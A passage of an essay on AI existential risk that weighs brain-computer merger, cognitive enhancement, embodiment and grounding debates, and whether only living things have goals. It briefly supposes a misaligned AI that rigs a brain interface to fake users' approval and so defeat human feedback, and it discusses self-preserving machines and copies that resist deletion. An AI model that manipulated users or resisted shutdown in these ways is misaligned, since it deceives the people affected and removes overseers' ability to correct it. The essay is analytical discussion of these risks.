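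The danger is greater if the interface can write to the brain as well as read from it. Urban warns in Wait But Why that a hacker might change someone's vote or identity without their knowing. A misaligned AI connected to the interface would already have that access. If its training had rewarded it for winning the user's approval, it could do so by making good decisions or by stimulating the brain circuits that produce the feeling of approval. In the second case, the user would sincerely defend the AI's plans. Buterin's safeguard, a person giving feedback at every step, would then fail because the AI would control the feedback.

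Doctors have already changed a patient's tastes by accident. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who received electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months after treatment began, he developed a sudden passion for Johnny Cash's music. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He is only one patient, and an accidental change in musical taste is very different from a deliberately installed political belief.

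A device that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger. But the AI's answers would still have to arrive through the eyes and ears, and the AI would feel much less like the third layer that Musk described.

### Would the merged person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that merging completely with AI might kill the person who tried it. A gradual procedure sounds safer than a sudden one. David Chalmers imagined a gradual replacement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Surgeons replace 1 per cent of the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. They replace another 1 per cent each month until, after 100 months, no neurons are left. Dave behaves normally throughout and says he feels fine.

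Dave's report settles very little. Schneider points out that nobody knows whether silicon chips can support consciousness (felt experience). If they can't, Dave's experience fades or stops at some point during those eight years, but the circuits keep producing the same words. In that case, she says, people could safely use chips only in parts of the brain that are not responsible for consciousness, so her objection does not rule out modest implants.

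She also asks whether a conscious silicon mind would be the same person. She adapts a story by Greg Egan in which people receive a device called a jewel at birth. The jewel learns to imitate the brain perfectly, and when people reach adulthood they have their brains removed. While both are working, the jewel seems to be a second mind, and Schneider sees no reason to think that destroying the brain would move the person into it. She concludes that people who have the operation probably kill themselves.

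Dave's case looks better because he never has two complete minds at once. But suppose the surgeons keep all the neurons they take out and, at the end, reassemble them into a working brain. The man with that brain says he is Dave. If he is right, the surgeons have spent eight years making a copy of Dave.

Chalmers believes that Dave survives the gradual procedure. A person can surely survive the replacement of 1 per cent of their brain, so it is hard to name a month in which Dave dies. But the same reasoning would imply that removing sand from a heap grain by grain never destroys the heap. Chalmers also argues that Dave would stay conscious. If his experience faded while his circuits worked perfectly, he would be rational but completely wrong about what he was feeling, which Chalmers finds implausible. Schneider can reply that replacing a brain may have this result, however implausible it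 seems.

Others argue that Dave survives because of psychological continuity, a view that goes back to John Locke. They hold that a person survives as long as memories, intentions and character carry on in an overlapping chain, whatever material supports them. The silicon Dave easily passes this test, but the man with the rebuilt brain may pass it too, and they can't both be Dave. Defenders usually add that the chain must not branch. Whether the silicon Dave is the original then depends, strangely, on what the surgeons do with some leftover tissue.

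Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. If two future men remember Dave's life and carry out his plans, Dave has what he had reason to want, even if neither of them is strictly him. On this view, Schneider may be right that the original person no longer exists but wrong to think this is a disaster, if the silicon mind is conscious.

Parfit also held that psychological connections come in degrees. He imagined surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo, until nothing was left of his own body or mind, or of what mattered in his survival. Merger as a defence against AI resembles this case more than Dave's, because circuits that copy Dave's neurons exactly would not make him more intelligent. To keep up with AI, he would need circuits that produce thoughts his neurons never could,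 and the more of his thinking they did, the less he would have in common with the man who agreed to the operation. An exact copy of his brain running at high speed might avoid this problem, but that would require uploading.

If a person merged with a machine slowly enough, the change might be no worse than growing up. Few adults mourn the four-year-old they used to be, although they have very little in common with that child. But merger differs from growing up because a company would design what the person becomes.

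### Making people smarter first

Some people who reject merger still want to improve human minds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent by biological means, in the hope that these people could solve the alignment problem. This would keep AI out of the brain, and the enhanced people would still be human, with recognisably human values. But those could include the worst human values, and some of these people might use their intelligence to build dangerous AI faster.

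Embryo selection is the best-known method. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants linked to intelligence, and implants the embryo with the highest score. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, assuming much better genetic prediction than anyone had. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection using the scores then available would add only about 2.5 points, less than the usual error of an IQ test.

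Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in a laboratory. Technicians would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, combine them with those of other selected embryos to make a new generation, and choose again. Five rounds might add up to 65 points, but nobody can yet do this with human cells. A mistake would also harm children who had no say.

Musk rejected genetics as "just too slow", because a human takes twenty years to become an adult. A child conceived early in 2027 would turn 20 late in 2047, about sixteen years after Musk now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence, and would still have to learn the field. To avoid the wait, two people writing as GeneSmith and kman proposed editing the genes of adults in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). But nobody has shown that changing these genes in an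 adult's brain would raise their intelligence, or found a way to deliver so many edits to enough brain cells.

Biological augmentation therefore depends on a halt lasting decades. Buterin's emergency measure would provide only one or two years, after which a child born from a selected embryo would be a toddler at most.

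## 2020 to 2026: What language models showed about minds without bodies

Musk and Buterin proposed that humans merge with machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares called for a halt to AI development, because all four expected software without a body to outthink people. Dreyfus and Brooks had doubted that this was possible, but the programs they criticised had so many other faults that nobody could tell how much the missing body mattered. Large language models are a better test. The early ones learned from text alone. If good thinking requires a body, such models should fail in ways that more text can't fix.

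### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) used a story to predict such a failure. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

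Small talk goes well, because a friendly chat only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

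The story rests on a definition of meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across. Form is the visible or audible side of language, such as marks on a page. Understanding an expression means recovering what the speaker used it to get across. A learner that only ever encounters form cannot do this, however many examples it sees. The same would be true of a model that had read every Java program but had never seen what any of them did when it ran.

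This argument combines a claim about meaning, which follows almost directly from the definition, with a prediction about behaviour. The octopus is supposed to be found out eventually, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This prediction has turned out badly. Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, or suggest improvements to a coconut catapult, because neural networks learn patterns that also apply to new messages. The octopus also had only two people's conversations to learn from, whereas language models learn from survival manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. A large and varied body of text rules out far more guesses about what a word could refer to than a few chats do, although Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text makes no difference.

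They can reasonably reply that current chatbots do not learn from form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that records results, such as unit tests, which are short checks stored with code that specify what a program should output for a given input. Companies now train models on images, people's ratings of answers and programs that run. The argument may therefore be right about a pure text predictor, but it no longer applies to the systems that people fear.

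Bender and Koller also concede that if models trained separately on two languages learned to translate accurately between them, this might show only that translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, an AI might plan, negotiate and run a company without understanding anything, and so could still compete with humans.

### Colour, pitch and taste from text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested how much language models learn about colour perception from text. They compared the distances between the models' internal representations of colour words with distances in a standard colour space, which reflect how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances matched significantly better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

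Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes, consonants, loudness levels and musical timbres. The models were given only text, such as a colour's numerical code, but their answers correlated with people's judgements in all six domains. The researchers could use these answers to rebuild the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum, and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. The models may simply have learned these facts from textbooks on perception, but even then they learned them without eyes or ears.

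A model may then learn a lot from a little contact with the world. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew simple grid worlds in text and gave models a few examples of what "left" meant in them. Small models struggled, but GPT-3, the largest they tried, could often apply related words such as "right" that they had not demonstrated. This suggests that the octopus might work out what many other words refer to if someone dropped a few labelled objects into the sea.

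### Where models and people differ

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only system and a grounded one give the same results on every test, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. It therefore focuses on the concepts where a difference is most likely. The comparison is about whether models work like human minds, a narrower question than whether they can think well.

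The largest comparison of this kind is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Six scales asked about the senses, five asked about parts of the body, and the other seven did not ask directly about the senses or movement. For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched one another's. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence of a weaker match.

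| Kind of scale | Example for the word "flower" | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement | How arousing is it? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it using your torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Text therefore seems to convey emotion and importance well, the senses less well, and movement worst of all. GPT-4 had also trained on images. In a preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), its ratings of how visual words are had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Its gains were largest on the scales most closely related to vision, so it is plausible that the images helped. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI did not disclose, and Marjieh's group found that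 its visual training gave it no particular advantage with colours.

The gap is also easy to narrow. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. The match between its arrangement of concepts and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English figure to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match on movement improved too. However, training in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings, so the model may have learned more about how people use a rating scale than about what it is like to smell a flower.

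People and models differ most when nobody tells them what to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and word association. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better. But when the researchers named 14 qualities, such as colour and morality, and asked how strongly each of 751 nouns related to them, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people.

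So the models have much of the information but, unlike people, do not bring it up unprompted. This is good evidence that they think about justice or art differently from us, but only weak evidence that they reason badly. A rival species could also outcompete us while having a very strange idea of justice.

### Do pictures and words lead to the same place?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that models trained on pictures and models trained on text develop more similar internal representations as they improve, because both learn the structure of the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, then the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to the picture's caption, and counted the overlap. Better language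 models overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model share some structure but are far from identical. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a text-only language model without changing either. They trained only a single linear layer, a simple mathematical conversion, to turn the vision model's output into input for the language model, which could then describe pictures. Even a vision model trained without language conveyed properties such as an animal's size, although it was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippopotamus or an elephant.

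Such a simple conversion could not work if the two models represented the world in unrelated ways. But the researchers needed captioned pictures to find the conversion, and captions supply the link between words and things that Bender and Koller said was missing from text. The experiment supports their claim that a link is needed, but it also shows that a camera and captions can provide one.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

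Performance tests bear more directly on the second species argument. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

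The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also commissioned much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so its own model's result warrants some caution. Neither point comes close to explaining the rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

Mathematics may be the subject in which a body matters least. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize that Chollet co-founded, is closer to what worried Dreyfus. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, without instructions. Players must act to find out what the controls do, which features matter and what counts as winning, and their score depends partly on how few actions they take. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent at the release in March. The foundation's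 later results pages, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, report 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for Astra in September.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and helps it keep track of earlier moves. This one used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The difference between the scores matters much less here than it does for ranking models, because neither harness gave Astra a body.

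These results refute the claim that software without a body cannot reason at a high level or cope with unfamiliar problems. They also count heavily against Dreyfus's view that a computer cannot acquire a sense of relevance, since a player without one could not win a game whose rules nobody has explained. They do not show that a mind could do without senses, because companies now train leading models on images as well as text. They also do not affect the claim that bodies make learning more efficient. Children learn to talk in a few years, while a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, according to an estimate cited by Xu and colleagues. Skill with physical objects is also a separate matter, as Moravec's paradox suggests.

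### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to keep what is right in the older arguments and drop the body. They use "grounding" much as Harnad did, but by embodiment they mean only presence in physical space. They define intelligence as four properties and ask what each requires:

1. Motivation. An agent with a goal has to rank some states of its environment above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it must get one from outside. Survival is one source, but Ma and Narayanan regard staying alive as simply a difficult, long-lasting goal, and they think a rich digital environment could pose an equally difficult one.
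2. Prediction. This requires neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone.
3. Understanding causes. An agent learns what causes what by acting and observing the result. It needs an environment with consistent rules, but a computer system can provide those.
4. Learning from experience. The agent needs grounded feedback about which outcomes are good and a method for reaching better ones. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way.

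Ma and Narayanan's case is strongest on causes and experience, because AI agents connected to tools already get this kind of feedback. It is weaker on motivation. One of their examples of how a system acquires values is human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, so the resulting goals may belong to the raters. Ma and Narayanan accept this, and say that a program that only follows instructions, without caring, could still be intelligent. Their argument supports cognitive viability and leaves agential viability open.

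The four properties may together be enough for intelligence without each being required, so their claim that grounding is necessary needs a further argument. They reply that prediction, the only one of the four that needs no grounding, would not by itself meet any of five standard definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's.

As an illustration, they imagine an agent on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money. It writes its own tools, sells code fixes, compares how much each line of work earns and expands the best. The agent thinks without a body and without ideas from a human, but it still needs a cooperative person with a bank account to set its goal, transfer money and get past websites that block bots.

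Ma and Narayanan also make two large concessions. They expect AI to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. The results of 2026 make this less likely than it seemed in January. They also allow that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as how hard to grip a cup, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require it. That is reasonable for thinking, but an AI that had to repair its own power supply would need physical intuition.

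### The case that a body is necessary

In the same month, a group of neuroscientists and engineers took the opposite side in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They argue that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities evolved continuously from the kind of complex behaviour seen in chimpanzees, dolphins and octopuses, which have no human language. A body that explores its surroundings also gets meaningful rewards and punishments from them. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the way to the "actual" kind.

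The argument from examples is weak because all those agents also have cells, DNA and a common ancestor, so the same reasoning would imply that general intelligence requires DNA. The distinction between simulated and actual intelligence is also hard to use, because a simulated proof that is correct is a real proof, even though a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

Some of the disagreement is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated creature as embodied if it senses and acts in a simulated world, has a body constrained by that world's physics, and keeps its identity over time. Ma and Narayanan would say the same creature has no body. Both groups could therefore be right about a mind that developed in a physics simulator. They still disagree about an agent that has only a command line. Broadening "embodied" to cover that agent too would make the hypothesis compatible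 with the kind of software Karnofsky fears.

Fellous and colleagues also criticize language models because they stop learning when their training ends, whereas animals learn all their lives. This is a real limitation, but it is separate from the lack of a body, and engineers might overcome it in software.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) also attribute the limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of self-awareness. They list embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. Astra's mathematics makes this claim less plausible for science, though solving a problem someone else has posed is easier than inventing a theory.

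In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) separates having a body from having symbols that are connected to the world, two requirements that critics often combine. A robot with faulty sensors has a body, but its symbols may have little to do with its surroundings. An instrument that never moves could connect symbols to the world without being much of a body. Bakshi concludes that the strong claim, that no disembodied system can achieve general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence. Bakshi instead defends the moderate claim that a body provides structures of thought that training on language cannot. Bakshi correctly notes that even robots that learn from physical movement usually start from a model trained on internet text and pictures, which reverses the order in which a child learns. However, the paper does not show that this order affects what the robot can eventually do.

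Bakshi also warns that models often master one benchmark and then fail the next, and ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the first ARC test, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, but only 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. But Astra's far higher score came less than six months later. New tests still expose weaknesses, though models now overcome them in months instead of years.

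### LeCun and world models

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the agent acted differently. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns one mostly by observation. It predicts an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. It chooses an action by simulating several in the world model and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence.

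In recent talks he has supported this with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but it treats every byte as equally useful, even though successive moments of vision are nearly identical. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they reason as well as anyone else. Their case is evidence against the importance of vision, but because they still have touch and hearing, it doesn't show that a mind can do without any contact with the world.

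LeCun has underestimated text before. In January 2022 he said that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly.

LeCun does not think intelligence requires a body. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated, so he is closer to Ma and Narayanan than to Fellous and colleagues. V-JEPA 2, a world model that his team at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide a robot arm in picking up unfamiliar objects. A machine can apparently learn to guide movement by sight largely from recordings of others, which the kitten in Held and Hein's carrier could not learn just by watching.

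### Does borrowed grounding run out?

A defender of embodiment can reply that language models depend on human bodies, because people with eyes and hands wrote the training text, and their experience shaped which words they put together. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes language as a source of grounding for this reason. Harnad makes a related suggestion in *Language writ large*, an article about ChatGPT. He still says that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but thinks that constraints within human language, at a large enough scale, may explain why their answers are so coherent.

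People also rely on language to understand things they have not experienced. Nobody has seen a living dinosaur, for example, and Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colours much as sighted people do. A small amount of direct experience may be enough to start with. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016) that about 1 per cent of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others.

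The reply is probably correct as history, but it does little to support the viability reply. Even if somebody had to have a body, it doesn't follow that the AI must have one. People also can't take back what a model has learned from them, because the model keeps it whether or not they are still there.

Borrowed grounding could still run out, sooner in some subjects than in others. It lasts longest in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its own answers. It runs out quickly for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people have but do not write down. The poor scores on movement in the study by Xu and colleagues fit this, since people rarely mention how their torsos move. Borrowed grounding also goes out of date. A model would have no information about a disease that appeared after its training until somebody described the symptoms or gave it access to test results.

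An AI system could fill all of these gaps without a living body. Cameras, laboratory instruments and robots could give it contact with the world that it did not get from human writers.

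## 2019 to 2026: Do only living things have goals of their own?

Cameras and robots could put an AI system in contact with the world without giving it goals. Ma and Narayanan left open whether a program can have goals of its own, and several biologists and neuroscientists think it can't. They argue that real goals come from having to stay alive. An animal that misjudges its surroundings may starve, so it has a reason to care what happens, whereas a program loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. If this is right, the premise Ngo trusted least, that AI systems will become agents with large goals of their own, is false.

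### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio complained that AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within the ranges that life requires, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio proposed using advances in soft robotics to build machines that would regulate themselves similarly. The machine's overriding goal would be to preserve itself, and it would track how well it was doing through something like feeling.

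Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals the network simulated accepting and refusing the effect, then took the option that would make it more accurate on recent examples. A misread digit could therefore harm its ability to learn.

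The researchers then kept swapping labels, so that pictures of zeros might count as nines. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. But Man and colleagues used only two simple image sets and did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. The benefit may have come entirely from adjusting the rate sensibly rather than from vulnerability.

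The experiment also raises a difficulty for the argument from life. The network was ordinary software, and its "need" was a number that its designers had decided to let vary. Either that is enough for software to have something at stake, or the result isn't evidence about real needs. The researchers asked what could go wrong with robots built for self-preservation, and mentioned empathy as a possible safeguard. Anyone who thinks that real goals come from vulnerability should find this line of research more worrying than chatbots.

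### Goals from outside

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Jaeger (2023) argues that an algorithm always gets its goals from outside and acts on somebody else's behalf, even if it can choose between tasks without supervision. He bases this on self-production, the process that Maturana and Varela used to define life. A bacterium swims towards food because it has to keep rebuilding itself, and nobody gave it that task. Its genes carry the code for enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genes, so the cell's "software" makes the "hardware" that runs it. Computer engineers deliberately keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

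He also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world" where everything is already well defined, so they cannot set goals or cope with ill-defined problems. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the claim about ill-defined problems, since the players had to work out for themselves what winning meant. Jaeger could reply that designers had fixed the goal of each game in advance, but this was equally true for human players.

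Training might also produce goals that nobody specified. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers this objection and answers that training only adjusts numbers on fixed hardware, whereas an embryo builds its own body. It concludes that an AI's goals are imposed, unlike an organism's inherent drive. This difference in origin is real, but it is little help in predicting what either will do. For example, a guided missile is just as dangerous to people near its target even though the target is set entirely from outside.

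### Evolution and the wish to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue more simply that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, is useful for reaching goals but does not supply them. People tend to assume that anything intelligent wants power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. But intelligent animals do not all seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for mates. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

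This is a good reason not to expect a chess program to crave power, but a weaker one for language models, which may pick up a wish for power by imitating people, as Russell warned. Zador and LeCun also say little about what a system might do to pursue a goal that people set badly.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), the writer Venkatesh Rao dismisses special fears of AI as nonsense, though he accepts that it carries ordinary engineering risks. He thinks talk of a superintelligence with intentions makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that system, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's description of conscious experience. A child develops a sense of self by learning to separate itself from the world. Rao argues that a model trained on text and pictures from the internet cannot do this, because such data is a junk heap rather than a world. He thinks a robot with a location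 and a body to protect might be able to, but he considers a dangerous one about as likely as the discovery of ghosts.

One reader asked in reply what would follow if training in robot bodies did produce AI that could plan and invent. The reader thought it was wrong to answer that nobody would ever build it, that it would never want to harm people, or that it would be unable to harm them. Rao also allows that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention without any experience, and it is hard to see why a thermostat that could plan would need experience either.

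### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more careful case for connecting minds with life, but it is mainly about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He opposes computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

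Seth argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Neurons fire to send signals, but some firing may also protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Nitric oxide, which carries messages in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. If details like these matter, nobody could build the circuits that replaced Dave's neurons in Chalmers's story.

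In Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, including those from inside the body, and uses the predictions to keep the body in a safe condition. Emotions feel good or bad, he says, because they are part of this regulation. Every cell also maintains itself, so Seth suspects that all experience depends on the process of staying alive.

Seth's doubts about AI do not depend on this whole theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that he thinks conscious AI on digital computers is very unlikely if computation is not enough for consciousness, whether or not life is necessary.

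Published commentaries on Seth's article question its details. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025) supports a biological view but denies that action exists mainly to make the senses more predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for years, catching whatever passes, but to mate and leave descendants he has to go out into a much less predictable world. The example also challenges the view that all real goals derive from self-preservation, because the spider risks his life to mate.

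In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner points out that engineers could build most of the properties on Seth's list into machines. Some already make chips with continuous signals and robots that act in the world. A biological naturalist must therefore either accept that such machines might soon qualify as conscious or keep changing the requirements to whatever machines still lack. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, questions whether anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness.

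### Mortal and immortal computation

Kleiner thinks the properties engineers could copy include mortal computation, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). On an ordinary computer, engineers can copy a trained network's numbers to another machine and get the same behaviour. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because the network's knowledge can survive the destruction of the first machine. Immortal computation uses a lot of energy because the hardware has to follow the software's instructions exactly.

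Hinton's alternative is to let each piece of hardware learn to use its own quirks. The parts could be cheap and irregular, and the machine might need far less power. But the numbers it learned would be useless on any other machine, and its knowledge would be lost when the machine broke. It could pass on its knowledge only by teaching another machine, much as a person teaches a student.

Seth argues that brains use so little energy that, if they compute at all, they probably do it in the mortal way. Digital AI may then lack something that consciousness requires. In talks from 2023 onwards, Hinton drew the more alarming conclusion that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains. His reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can study different material and then combine the changes to their numbers. A large model may have a trillion of these numbers, whereas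 people share what they learn in sentences that, by Hinton's estimate, each convey only about 100 bits.

An immortal digital system does lose less when one computer fails, but it is also harder to get rid of because people would have to find and delete every copy. It is unclear what self-preservation would mean for such a system. It might protect one running copy, the stored numbers or the success of its task, and these can require different actions.

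### Consciousness, caring and competence

The argument from life combines claims about three different things:

- Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee.
- Caring about survival means that continuing to exist matters to the system for its own sake.
- Competent goal pursuit is choosing actions that make a particular result more likely, and changing the plan when something gets in the way.

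Being conscious, trying to stay alive and pursuing a goal do not always occur together. Someone with severe depression is conscious but may no longer care about living. A bacterium acts to stay alive, probably without any experience. A satellite navigation program finds a new route when a driver misses a turn, but it feels nothing and doesn't mind being switched off. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes two systems that both learn, cooperate and give up small gains for distant goals, although only one is conscious. Some biological naturalists have to accept that such a pair is possible.

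Seth makes much the same distinction. He treats planning towards a goal as part of intelligence, which is about what a system does, and he allows that accurate simulations of intelligence may count as intelligence. He also suggests that some forms of intelligence may be possible only in living things, but he doesn't show that planning a takeover is one of them. So even if he is right about consciousness, that would not refute the second species argument, which requires only that an AI competently pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want.

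Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists three reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals that have nothing to do with life, though she then criticises the wider argument. First, systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will pay for them. Second, training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. Third, "coherence arguments" hold that an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources, for instance by paying to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again.

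### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

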